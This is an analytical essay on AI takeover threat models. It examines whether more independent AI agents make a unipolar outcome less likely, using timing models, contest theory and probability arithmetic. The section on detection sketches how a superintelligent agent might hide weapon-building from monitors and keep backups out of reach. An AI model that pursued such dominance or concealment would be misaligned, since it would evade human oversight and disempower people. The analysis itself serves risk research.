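# How the number of independent AI agents affects the chance that one of them achieves dominance

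## Background: one dominant agent or several, and the two-agent timing model

An AI agent is an AI system that makes and carries out plans to achieve goals, whether its own or ones that somebody gave it. If several powerful AI agents exist at about the same time, one might permanently disable or subdue all the others, which is called a unipolar outcome. In a multipolar outcome, two or more agents survive with the power to pursue their own goals. People usually expect a multipolar outcome to be more likely when there are more agents, because an agent that wants to dominate has more rivals to beat.

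Agents are independent if they have different goals, control separate resources and are not under common direction. A thousand copies of one model that all follow a single plan therefore count as one agent. N is the total number of independent agents, so an attacker faces N − 1 rivals.

The literature usually concerns agents that meet fairly demanding criteria. In Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a planner has "strategic awareness" if it understands the world well enough to predict, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings. An agent without that awareness might be very capable at chemistry or programming and still never consider attacking a rival.

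A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one agent achieve complete dominance. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. The same paper describes a multipolar scenario as one in which agents stall before any of them gains this advantage, for instance because of a treaty, and it leaves open that one agent might still take over later. A unipolar outcome, by contrast, is permanent by definition.

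Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace the expectation of such an advantage to two beliefs. The first is that AI systems will at some point do most AI research, after which any gap between the leader and the rest will reinforce itself and keep widening. The second is that a wide enough gap would yield weapons that neutralise an opponent's defences cheaply. These arguments mostly concern a state or company that keeps its AI under control, but they also apply to an AI agent that pursues power for itself.

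*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the advantage may depend on the distance to competitors rather than on absolute ability. If today's capability is level 1, an actor at level 30 might dominate competitors at level 15 but not competitors only slightly behind it. This complicates any claim about the number of agents, because one agent can be far ahead of most of its rivals but barely ahead of one.

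Whether a unipolar outcome would be worse for people is disputed, and is a separate question from how likely one is. Suppose each new agent has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. A unipolar outcome then has a ten per cent chance of leaving a friendly agent in charge, whereas a large surviving population would contain about one friendly agent in ten, and those might protect human interests. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use this thought experiment to support a tentative preference for multipolar outcomes, though they grant that people could become casualties of a long war between the surviving agents. Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees counts against that preference, since chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human being or institution rules the world.

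### The claim about numbers and the draft it comes from

The most explicit treatment of those odds is *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They ask how probable a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists. Most of the paper concerns two agents, but they also conclude, for three reasons, that having more agents lowers the chance of a unipolar outcome.

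1. An attacker has to divide its resources among its attacks, so each attack takes longer.
2. The attacker must beat every rival, and each extra rival adds a condition that it has to meet.
3. Each agent faces more agents that might attack it, which makes defending more attractive compared with attacking.

They call this a general rule, but say the result still depends on the times involved and on what the agents believe and want.

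The paper is a draft, written for the midpoint of a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and posted to get comments, especially pointers to related work. No finished version seems to have followed. The Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* and *Simon Goldstein* pages both list the paper without a journal, although the first marks another paper by the same pair as published. The Alignment Forum profile of Kirk-Giannini also describes the post as a draft. The two-agent mathematics is simple enough for a reader to check line by line. The part on many agents deserves more caution because it is mostly informal, with a formal statement in an appendix and no worked numbers.

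### A given agent's chance and any agent's chance

"The chance of dominance" can mean the chance that a particular agent, such as the one built by a given company, becomes dominant, or the chance that some agent does. Only the second is the probability of a unipolar outcome.

They are easy to relate. At most one agent can end up dominant, because dominance means having disabled or subdued all the rest. The events exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

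chance of a unipolar outcome = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

where pᵢ is the chance that agent i dominates. If every agent has the same chance p, the sum is N × p.

If two agents each have a 0.30 chance of achieving dominance, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 0.60. If there are four agents and the extra competition cuts each one's chance to 0.20, the chance of a unipolar outcome rises to 0.80, even though each agent's chance is a third lower. Going from two agents to four makes a unipolar outcome less likely only if each agent's chance falls below 0.15. In general, adding agents makes a unipolar outcome less likely only if each agent's chance, p, falls faster than 1/N, where N is the number of agents.

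Arithmetic alone guarantees some fall in p as the number of agents grows, because their probabilities of dominating cannot sum to more than one. Among ten agents, the average probability cannot exceed 0.10, even if one of them is certain to win. So the worse odds for a company's agent in a crowded field don't tell us whether the field will end up with a single dominant agent.

Two of the three reasons, divided effort and the need to beat every rival, explain why a given attacker is less likely to succeed. The conclusion, however, is about the chance that any agent in the population achieves dominance. In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, these two chances are the same because only the leader ever attacks, so if it fails, nobody dominates. Once other agents may attack too, a lower chance for each attacker doesn't necessarily mean a lower chance that any agent dominates,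 because more agents also means more attempts.

"The leader" is whichever agent is finished first. If two developers are equally likely to finish first and the leader wins with probability 0.92, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 0.92, but each developer's agent has a 0.46 chance of winning.

### Building the two-agent model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their model the lag-attack-defence model. It turns the contest into a race against the clock, and everything that might help an agent (computing power, intelligence, access to the internet) enters only by making some step quicker or slower. There are four durations:

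- Takeoff time (T): how long an agent needs, from coming into existence, until it is acting autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag (L): how long after the leader's takeoff begins the rival's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (A): how long an agent that has finished its takeoff needs to plan and carry out an attack that disables an undefended rival.
- Defence time (D): how long an agent that has finished its takeoff needs to put up a defence that stops such an attack.

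Start a clock at the moment the leader's takeoff begins. The leader finishes its takeoff at time T and can strike at time T + A. The rival only begins its takeoff at time L. It finishes at L + T and has its defence up at L + T + D. The leader wins if its attack lands before the defence is ready:

T + A < L + T + D

Takeoff time stands on both sides, so it drops out, and what remains is

A < D + L

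The leader wins when its attack time is shorter than the rival's defence time plus the lag. Otherwise the rival's defence is ready in time, the attack fails and the outcome is multipolar.

To illustrate the cancellation with made-up figures, suppose takeoff lasts 200 days, an attack takes 10 days, a defence takes 5, and the rival is 8 days behind the leader. The leader strikes on day 210, three days before the rival would have been safe. If takeoff lasts only 20 days, the leader strikes on day 30 and the rival would have been safe on day 33. A faster takeoff makes both dates earlier by the same amount, so the margin is still three days.

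The rival survives only if D < A − L, which means it must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by more than the lag. In the example, it would have to finish in under two days. If the lag is longer than the attack time, A − L is negative and no defence can be quick enough, because the attack arrives before the rival has finished its takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this as a bias towards offence.

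The lag also differs from the other two times in that scarce resources do not lengthen it. In the paper's example, an attack takes 100, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins because the rival needs 101 to be protected. If both agents have less computing power or money, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 while the rival needs only 75 + 51 = 126, and the rival survives. Scarcity can save the rival in this way only if attacking is slower than defending. If attacking is faster, it remains faster when both times grow in proportion, and the leader still wins.

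The result that takeoff time is irrelevant holds only if A, D and L are fixed and the agents take equally long. Takeoff could easily affect A, D and L, since an agent that becomes superintelligent before it starts acting on its own would presumably both attack and defend faster. If the rival takes ten days longer than the leader, the effect is the same as adding ten days to the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that takeoff times might differ because constraints that keep an agent aligned with human values might make it slightly less capable than an agent without them.

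Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. In his illustration, an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach a "crossover point" and three months for the rest. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence at month 12, while its follower, which started at month 6, reaches the crossover point only at month 15. When progress speeds up, a modest lead in time becomes an enormous lead in ability. In the lag-attack-defence model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because an attack always works on an undefended rival and never works on a defended one, whatever their relative abilities. This result follows from leaving relative ability out of the model, so it does little to answer Bostrom, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff would matter if success depended on strength.

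### The six orderings

Nobody knows the values of A, D and L, but some conclusions depend only on their order. The leader wins if A < D + L, so it wins whenever D or L alone is larger than A. If defending takes longer than attacking (D > A), the leader wins even if both agents started at the same moment. If the lag is longer than the attack time (L > A), it wins however short the defence time is. Ignoring ties, these two conditions settle four of the six possible orders.

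The table gives the six orders together with the probabilities that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign to them in an example.

| Order, longest time first | Outcome | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L > A > D | Unipolar | 0.70 |
| L > D > A | Unipolar | 0.20 |
| D > A > L | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| D > L > A | Unipolar | 0.01 |
| A > L > D | Depends on the values | 0.04 |
| A > D > L | Depends on the values | 0.04 |

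A unipolar outcome is guaranteed unless the attack time is the longest of the three times. If it is the longest, the leader wins only if the attack time is shorter than the lag and defence time combined. For example, with an attack time of 10, a lag of 6 and a defence time of 5, the leader wins because 10 is less than 11. With a lag of 4 and a defence time of 3, the three times rank in the same order, but the rival survives because 10 is more than 7.

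### The two examples worked through

The example in the table belongs to someone who expects a lag of months, attack and defence times of days, and a defence that takes about half as long as an attack. The four orders that guarantee a unipolar outcome sum to

0.70 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.92

This is a lower bound. The remaining 0.08 is the probability of the two undecided orders, which may also lead to a unipolar outcome in some cases, so the full probability is between 0.92 and 1.

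Almost all of the 0.92 depends on the leader's head start, which could be expected to shrink with more developers. The orders in which the lag exceeds the attack time add up to 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.91, while those in which defending takes longer than attacking add up to only 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.22. The two sets overlap by 0.21, so the total is 0.92. Without confidence in a long lag, the relation between attack and defence guarantees a bound of only 0.22.

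Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think there is a provisional case for giving both inequalities, including D > A, a fairly high probability. Their view of attack and defence is therefore more favourable to the leader than the example is. The case comes from computer security. Suppose the attacker and the defender can each find one flaw in the defender's systems. The defender is safe only if both find the same one. With a hundred equally findable flaws, the chance of that is one in a hundred. The attacker's advantage may reverse when investment is high enough for a defender to find and repair nearly every flaw. So the argument is strongest for agents that have invested little in defence, and it is an analogy from today's networks rather than a measurement of conflict between AI agents.

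For a single figure instead of a bound, one can give each time a probability distribution. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, each fixed by a mean and a standard deviation (SD). Their second case has these values, in no stated unit:

- lag: mean 15, SD 3
- attack time: mean 30, SD 3
- defence time: mean 3, SD 1

Define the leader's margin as M = D + L − A, so that the leader wins when M is above zero. Sums and differences of independent normal variables are normal too. The means add and subtract, and the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) all add:

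mean of M = 3 + 15 − 30 = −12

variance of M = 1² + 3² + 3² = 19

SD of M = √19 ≈ 4.36

The leader wins only if M is at least 12 above its mean, which is 12 / 4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations. For a normal variable, the probability of this is about 0.003, so the probability of a multipolar outcome is about 0.997.

In the other case, the lag has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation (SD) of 3, the attack time a mean of 6 and an SD of 1, and the defence time a mean of 3 and an SD of 1. The mean margin is therefore 3 + 60 − 6 = 57, with an SD of √11 ≈ 3.3. The rival survives only if the margin falls about 17 SDs below its mean, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is practically 1.

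The calculation with the variance of 19 treats the three times as independent, which is doubtful because whatever makes agents quick at finding flaws would speed up both attack and defence. If attack and defence times were perfectly correlated, the variance would be 13 and the probability would drop from 0.003 to about 0.0004. Normal distributions also allow impossible negative durations, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note, but this hardly affects these results.

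The spread of the inputs matters more. With standard deviations this small, the probability of a unipolar outcome rises from near zero to near one over a narrow range of average lags. If only the average lag changes in the 0.003 case, the probability is about 0.05 at a lag of 20, 0.5 at 27, and about 0.97 at 35. A much wider distribution would better represent uncertainty about whether the lag will be two weeks or two months, and it would give a much less extreme probability. Both cases are best read as demonstrations of the method rather than as forecasts.

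### Assumptions that matter for larger numbers

The draft lists eight assumptions behind the simple model. Some of them do little harm with two agents and a great deal with ten.

The model has fixed roles: the leader attacks and the rival defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later let both agents choose. If the rival attacks while the leader defends, the lag delays the attack instead of the defence. The rival is ready to attack at L + T + A and the leader is safe at T + D, so the attack succeeds if A + L < D. With an attack time of 5 days, a lag of 10 and a defence time of 20, a leader that chose to defend would lose. They think this changes little, since a leader that can attack first has good reason to do so and the rival has good reason to fear it. (How agents weigh such choices, especially when they do not know whether they are ahead, is a matter of expected utility.) But when both agents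 can choose to attack, either might become dominant, so the chance of a unipolar outcome includes the rival's chance as well as the leader's.

In the two-agent timing model, an attack always succeeds against an agent without a completed defence and always fails against an agent with one. Economic models of conflict mostly use probabilities instead. In one formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, the leader's chance of winning is C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and its rival devote to the conflict and m sets how much an advantage in computing power matters. A leader that devotes twice as much as its rival would win two times in three if m is 1, and four times in five if m is 2. Because it would never be certain of winning, it would be less likely to win all of several such contests than to win one.

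The model has a single round, so no agent can regroup, try again or attack an exhausted survivor. This is tolerable with two agents, because a successful attack settles the contest. With five, a leader might disable three rivals and fail against the fourth. That outcome counts as multipolar and the model ends there, although a contest between two survivors has very different prospects from a contest among five. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say in a footnote that their model could be used to explore partial victories.

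The agents also do not bargain. War usually destroys something both sides could have shared, so rational opponents should prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon argues that they sometimes fight anyway because they hide their strength from each other or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein believe that both obstacles would exist between AI agents, and that even if a rival made concessions, the leader would still have strong reasons to attack afterwards. They allow that large gains from trade might change this and would favour a multipolar outcome. With two agents, the only possible deal is between attacker and target, but a third agent would allow two to combine against one.

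The appendix on many agents adds a last assumption to the eight, that a completed defence stops attacks from every source. An agent therefore takes the same time to build its defence whether it has one possible attacker or twenty, while an attacker must succeed against each rival separately and so has to divide its effort. Part of the advantage that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find in large numbers comes from this asymmetry. The assumption is plausible if defending means repairing one's own flaws, since a repaired flaw is closed to every attacker. It is much less plausible if attackers use different methods that each require a different countermeasure, because extra agents would then lengthen the defence time as well as the attack time.

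## The requirement to defeat every opponent

With two agents, the leader achieves dominance if its attack lands before its rival finishes a defence. With five agents, it must win four such races, and losing any one makes the outcome multipolar. Each extra rival therefore seems to make dominance harder. How much harder depends on how independent the races are, and in the simplest version of the model they are hardly independent.

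### One timing condition for each rival

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the formal version in the second appendix of their draft. Attack time, defence time and lag mean the same as before, but each rival j now has its own. A_j is the time an attack on j takes, D_j is j's defence time, and L_ij is j's lag behind the attacker i, which is negative if j started first.

If i started before j, it beats j when

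A_j < D_j + L_ij

or when j does not try to defend itself. If i started after j, the same condition holds with a negative lag, and i also needs j not to attack, because j would strike first. Agent i becomes dominant only if it beats every j.

Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 4, and the leader's three rivals are 5, 20 and 60 days behind. The rivals will be safe 9, 24 and 64 days after the leader finishes its takeoff. The leader's attacks land on day 10, so they disable the second and third rivals but fail against the first. The leader and the first rival both survive, so the outcome is multipolar.

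The appendix treats defeating only some rivals as a complete failure. Each agent either attacks all the others or attacks none, and it places the same value on every outcome in which it and at least one rival survive. Disabling nine of ten rivals is therefore worth no more to it than disabling none. A real agent would presumably prefer facing one rival to facing ten, but the simplification does no harm if the only question is whether a single agent remains.

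The appendix also assumes that an agent beats any rival behind it that attacks instead of defending, because the leader always strikes first. This is true if all attack times are equal, but the appendix lets them vary with the target. Suppose the leader needs 30 days to disable a well-protected rival that is 10 days behind, while the rival needs only 5 days to disable the leader. The rival then disables the leader on day 15, before the leader's attack succeeds. To beat a rival that attacks, the leader also needs A_j < A_i + L_ij, where A_j is the time it takes to disable the rival, A_i is the time it takes to disable the leader, and L_ij is the leader's head start. Each additional rival with a strong defence is another chance for the leader to be disabled first, so the appendix somewhat understates how hard it is to beat many opponents.

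### When beating the closest rival is enough

If the attack time A and defence time D are the same for all rivals, and attacking one rival does not slow the attack on another, the leader's conditions become A < D + L₁, A < D + L₂ and so on. These differ only in the lag L, so a leader that meets the condition with the smallest lag meets all the others.

If the closest rival in the example were 7 days behind instead of 5, the leader would beat it by a day (10 < 11). It would then also beat the rivals 20 and 60 days behind, and a hundred more that started later still. The chance of a unipolar outcome is the chance of beating the closest rival, whatever N is.

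This considerably weakens one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's three reasons. Each extra rival does add a condition, as they say, but that condition does not lower the leader's chance of dominance if the leader is bound to meet it whenever it meets one of the others. Under these assumptions, the number of rivals has no effect of its own.

Extra rivals can still matter if one of them starts closer behind the leader than anyone else, which becomes more likely as more developers enter the field. They can also matter if the leader has to divide its effort among them and each attack slows down, or if they differ in how quickly they defend themselves or how hard they are to attack.

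Differences of this kind can make a distant rival the dangerous one. The leader's margin over rival j is

M_j = D_j + L_ij − A_j

and it becomes dominant only if its smallest margin is above zero. Take a rival that is 30 days behind but runs on isolated hardware, so that an attack on it takes 40 days, and suppose it needs 2 days to defend itself. The margin is 2 + 30 − 40 = −8. A leader could beat a rival one week behind and still fail against this one. As long as the leader stays the same, adding a rival can lower the smallest margin or leave it alone, but it can never raise it.

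Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a more varied population, whose members have different vulnerabilities, would make a multipolar outcome more likely. Their reason is that attacks would take longer, since the attacker would have to plan for each kind of target. Variety also makes the leader's success against one rival less likely to coincide with success against the others, an effect they don't discuss.

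### Multiplying the chances

Since nobody knows the margins, the most anyone can give is a probability of beating each rival. If these probabilities are independent, so that success against one rival says nothing about success against another, the chance of beating all k rivals is their product:

chance of beating every rival = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

If the leader has exactly a 0.92 chance of defeating each rival (the two-agent example gave 0.92 as a lower bound), its chance of defeating all of them is 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72 with four rivals and 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43 with ten. The chance first drops below one half with nine rivals. To have a 0.92 chance of defeating all ten, the leader would need a chance of about 0.992 against each, cutting its risk of failure per rival to about a tenth.

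Independence is a poor assumption for the 0.92, because that number describes someone's uncertainty about how long attacks, defences and lags will be in general. If attacks turn out to be much slower than expected, they will probably be slower against all ten rivals. The leader would then fail against several of them at once, which is no worse for it than failing against one.

A simple way to represent a shared cause is to imagine two equally likely worlds. In one of them attacking is easy, and the leader has a 0.99 chance against each rival. In the other it is harder and the chance is 0.85. The average is still 0.92, but against ten rivals the leader's chance is

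½ × 0.99¹⁰ + ½ × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ ½ × 0.904 + ½ × 0.197 ≈ 0.55

instead of 0.43. With perfect correlation the leader beats either every rival or none, and its chance stays at 0.92 however many there are.

| Number of rivals | Independent chances | Even mix of 0.99 and 0.85 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

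The shared cause makes little difference when there are four rivals but a very large difference when there are fifty. Nearly all of the 0.30 in the last row comes from the easy world, because in the hard world fifty rivals are almost certain to stop the leader.

The timing model itself produces some correlation. In the earlier example with normal distributions, an average lag of 35 gave the leader a probability of about 0.97 against one rival. For ten such rivals whose lags and defence times vary independently, the product rule gives a probability of 0.71 that the leader beats them all. If the attack time is uncertain but the same against all ten, that probability is about 0.81.

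Correlation can also reduce the leader's chance of defeating every rival. A method of attack that works against some designs might be useless against others, so that the leader nearly always fails against at least one rival. In the extreme case, it never fails against more than one. If it has a 0.92 chance against each of ten rivals, its chance of beating them all is then 1 − 10 × 0.08 = 0.20. The same 0.92 chance against each rival is therefore compatible with anything from 0.20 to 0.92 against the whole group. An estimate of the leader's chance against a typical rival is of little use without knowing how similar the rivals are, because agents that share a design would tend to be defeated together.

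### Contests that one side must win everywhere

The product rule assumes fixed chances of winning, but agents can choose how hard to fight. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a game with the same lopsided structure, in which one player must hold several fronts and the other needs to win only one. Economists call this a weakest-link contest because the first player is only as safe as its weakest front.

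Clark and Konrad call the player that must win everywhere the defender, which fits a country behind a line of dikes or a company guarding its network. An agent seeking dominance is an attacker, but it too must win everywhere, because a single surviving rival is enough to prevent its dominance. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, call this a "best-shot" network, in which the attacker has to take every target and the defender needs to keep only one.

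One flaw that a rival has missed may be enough to disable it, but the leading agent needs such a flaw in every rival to become dominant. The common remark that an attacker needs to be lucky only once therefore applies only to an attack on a single rival.

In Clark and Konrad's game, both players decide at the same time how much to spend on each front, and neither gets its spending back. A player's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total spending there, and each front is decided independently. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) restates the solution and applies it to four fronts. In the paper's first case, winning is worth 200 to the player that must win everywhere and 40 to its opponent. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan alone, the player that must win everywhere spends 16.1 on each front and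 its opponent spends 3.2.

The player that must win everywhere thus outspends its opponent five to one and has a 5/6 chance of winning any given front. Its chance of winning all four is (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.48, so it loses slightly more often than it wins.

If the opponent's prize rises from 40 to 80, the first player's expected gain after spending falls to zero, and it gives up without spending anything 17% of the time. In general, its expected gain is zero whenever its prize is no more than n − 1 times the opponent's, where n is the number of fronts. With prizes of 200 and 40, that happens at six fronts. At ten fronts, the same formulas imply that it gives up 44% of the time and wins on every front only about 19% of the time. If the two prizes are equal, which seems a fair guess when one side wants dominance and the other wants to survive, two fronts are enough to reduce its expected gain to zero.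 Clark and Konrad find that when there are many fronts, this player still fares badly even if it has an advantage on every one.

A would-be dominant agent that gives up does not try to disable its rivals. More rivals can therefore make attempts rarer as well as less successful. The product rule leaves out the drop in attempts.

The game assumes that both players are ready from the start, so its result is most relevant to agents that finish their takeoffs at nearly the same time. A rival still in its takeoff cannot contest its front, and a leader months ahead could take ten such fronts with almost no effort.

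It also assumes independent luck, which was doubtful in the product rule but matters less here. Kovenock and Roberson solve a version without luck, in which the larger force always wins a front. The player that must win everywhere still has an expected gain of zero if there are enough fronts, because it has to build strength on every front while its opponent picks one at random. With prizes of 200 and 40, five fronts are enough.

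Independent rivals also differ from a single player with one budget, because nobody directs them and each wants to be among the survivors. Kovenock and Roberson mention a version of the contest between groups, in which the group that needs only one success leaves all the fighting to one member. Rivals that each face destruction have less reason to rely on somebody else, so the leader should expect resistance on every front.

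Kovenock and colleagues also had 96 students play the game with four fronts. When the prize rose for the player who needed only one success, that player spent more and won more often, as the theory predicts. But in the version with luck, where the theory predicts that this player will contest all four fronts, the player contested at most one in more than half of the rounds. The experiment supports the theory's basic incentives, but it didn't test what happens when the number of fronts changes, because every treatment had four.

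### How an attack on one rival warns the rest

Neither the timing model nor the contest game accounts for the warning that an attack on one agent could give the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each agent decides without knowing what the others have decided, so no rival can react when another is attacked.

In the simplest version of their model, a warning would hardly matter, because every rival begins its defence as soon as it can. A warning matters when rivals may spend their time on other goals. A leader can then beat a rival either by being quick or because the rival has not bothered to defend itself. If rivals can see an attack coming, the leader can no longer count on finding them undefended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related point about two agents. If the rival will know that an attack is planned, it is much less likely to remain undefended, and the leader has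 to take that into account.

Suppose the undefended rivals need 2 days to notice an attack on one of them and 5 days to build a defence, so they are safe 7 days after the first visible strike. A leader that can disable one rival every 3 days succeeds on days 0, 3 and 6, but the fourth rival is defended by day 9. The number of rivals matters here even though they are all identical, because the leader needs more time to defeat more rivals but still has only 7 days. The first strike might help the remaining rivals further if it reveals the method of attack, since they could then repair the flaw the leader used in less than 5 days.

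The leader can avoid this by attacking every rival at once, but it then has to prepare all the attacks before launching any, and someone may discover the preparations. Discovery becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. If each preparation independently has a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19 with four rivals and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40 with ten.

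Writers on computer security have made this argument about ordinary intrusions. In 2009, Richard Bejtlich used the term "intruder's dilemma" to describe how a defender has to notice only one sign of an intruder in order to respond, and how a bigger intrusion leaves more signs. David Bianco argues that an attacker must avoid mistakes throughout the attack, while the defender has to detect it only once. On this view, the chance of detection grows with the size and number of attacks. Rivals can make this harder for the leader by hiding how good their detection is, because the leader then cannot tell whether it has been noticed.

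However, detecting the plan helps a rival only if it has time to respond. Discovering it an hour before the strike is no use if the rival's defence takes five days. One rival's discovery also protects the others only if it tells them or they can see its reaction. And the 5% chances would not be independent if the leader used the same concealment against every rival, since the rivals would then tend to either all see through it or all miss it.

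The most serious reply to arguments from detection is that a superintelligent attacker might prepare where its rivals cannot observe it. It could move some assets underground or into space, build up industry there at an accelerating rate, and attack only when it had a weapon that nobody expected. It would not need human collaborators, who might expose the plan, and it could keep backups beyond the reach of retaliation. Arguments from detection depend on defenders being able to monitor the places where an attack might begin and recognise the signs of one. An agent that invents new weapons and tactics could prevent both.

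If this is right, the chance of detection depends little on the number of rivals, because the attacker has only one factory to hide whether it is making weapons to use against two rivals or twenty. The strikes would still be visible, but they might come too close together for anyone to respond.

Building industry in secret takes time, however, which lengthens the attack time and gives rivals longer to finish their defences. This strategy is most plausible for an agent with a long lead, which would probably win in the timing model anyway. Rivals that are only slightly behind could also hide assets. This is a particular problem for an agent that must defeat every opponent, because it would have to find all of each rival's hidden assets. A rival that rebuilds from a backup has not been permanently disabled.

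## Dividing attack effort among several rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein infer that if a leader has to defeat every rival, each attack will take longer because the leader must divide its resources. Whether the delay saves any rival depends on how the leader schedules its attacks and whether a second attack needs much new work.

### Attacking in parallel or in sequence

One of their examples has an average attack time of 6 and an average defence time of 3, which can be read as days. Suppose the leader needs 6 days to disable one rival using all its resources, and four times as long using a quarter of them. If it attacks four rivals in parallel with equal shares, every attack lands on day 24, counted from the end of its takeoff. If it attacks them one at a time with all its resources, the attacks land on days 6, 12, 18 and 24.

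| Rival | Attack lands, in sequence | Attack lands, in parallel | Rival is safe, with lags of 10, 20, 30 and 40 days | Rival is safe, with lags of 4, 8, 12 and 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | Day 6 | Day 24 | Day 13 | Day 7 |
| Second | Day 12 | Day 24 | Day 23 | Day 11 |
| Third | Day 18 | Day 24 | Day 33 | Day 15 |
| Fourth | Day 24 | Day 24 | Day 43 | Day 19 |

With the longer lags, the leader meets every deadline if it attacks its rivals one at a time, but is too late to stop the two closest if it attacks them all at once. The same budget therefore makes it dominant only if it attacks in sequence. With the shorter lags, attacking in sequence meets the closest rival's deadline with a day to spare but misses the second closest's by a day, so the outcome is multipolar under either schedule.

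The lags in both cases are evenly spaced, which makes a general rule easy to see. If each rival starts g days after the one before, the k-th attack lands on day k × A and the k-th rival is safe on day D + k × g. The leader therefore needs

k × (A − g) < D

for every rival k. If the spacing g is at least as long as the attack time A, this holds for any number of rivals, because a new target never becomes urgent before the leader has finished with the last one. If the spacing is shorter, the leader falls A − g days further behind with each attack and has only D days to lose. With a spacing of 4 days it loses 2 days per rival and fails at the second. With a spacing of 5.5 days it would beat five rivals and fail at the sixth. So under these assumptions extra rivals defeat a leader only if they start closer together than the time one attack takes.

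If the leader prepares all four attacks before launching any, to avoid warning the later targets, it strikes no rival before day 24. With the longer lags, waiting that long would mean losing its chance to stop the two closest rivals.

Parallel attacks look better if resources speed up an attack less than proportionally. If an attack with a quarter of the resources takes only twice as long, four parallel attacks all finish on day 12, before all four deadlines in the case with longer lags. If an attack consists mostly of waiting, for example until the target installs an update, all four could finish on day 6. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's point about divided resources therefore applies only to work that more resources would speed up.

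### When the search takes a random time

Finding a software flaw is partly luck. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) represents this with a game in which the defender commits to its security spending and the attacker then responds by choosing a search effort a. The attacker finds a flaw after a random time that averages 1/(r × a), where r is the rate of discovery per unit of effort. A quarter of the effort therefore makes the average search four times as long, as in the example above. The paper assumes this relationship rather than deriving it from measurements.

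If each of the leader's attacks takes a random time of this kind with an average of 6 days, the outcome is no longer certain in either case. With the longer lags, a leader that attacks in sequence has about a 0.89 chance of disabling the closest rival in time and about a 0.80 chance of beating all four. With the shorter lags, these chances are 0.69 and 0.30. The three extra rivals therefore reduce the leader's chance only slightly when they are far apart, but by more than half when they are close together.

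Random search times also narrow the gap between attacking rivals all at once and attacking them in sequence. If the leader searches for flaws in all four rivals at once and, after each success, moves the freed effort to the remaining targets, its successes come every 6 days on average, the same as in sequence. But the order in which it defeats them is random, so the closest rival may still be undefeated on day 13.

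The defender in the paper's model searches too. Imagine that each rival has one serious flaw, that all the agents start at the same moment, and that the leader and each rival search equally fast. Against one rival, the leader finds the flaw first half the time. If it could give its full effort to each of four rivals at once, its chance of beating them all would be (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. With a single budget, the leader and four rivals are all searching at the start, so the next discovery is the leader's with probability 1/5. If it succeeds, three rivals remain and the probability is 1/4, and so on:

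1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/120

The difference between 1/16 and 1/120 comes entirely from dividing the effort. For a leader that searches ten times as fast as any rival, the corresponding chances are 0.68 and 0.42. A large speed advantage therefore makes up for much of the loss, but not all of it.

### Fixed costs and costs per target

So far, each attack has required entirely separate work, but some of the work may be common to all of them. Let F be the number of days needed to find a method and c the number of days needed to apply it to one target. An agent that attacks its rivals one at a time completes the k-th attack on day F + k × c.

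Suppose the method takes 5 days and each target takes 1 day. The first attack still lands on day 6, but the others follow on days 7, 8 and 9. A leader whose rivals lag by 4, 8, 12 and 16 days failed in the earlier case, but now beats them all with time to spare. If instead the method takes 1 day and each target takes 5, the attacks land on days 6, 11, 16 and 21. The leader beats only the closest rival, because an attack that lands just as a defence is ready comes too late.

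When the same method works against every rival, we only need to compare c with the spacing between rivals. If c is no longer than that spacing, a leader that beats its closest rival also beats all the others, however many there are. Having to divide resources therefore protects a crowded field mainly when each target needs separate work.

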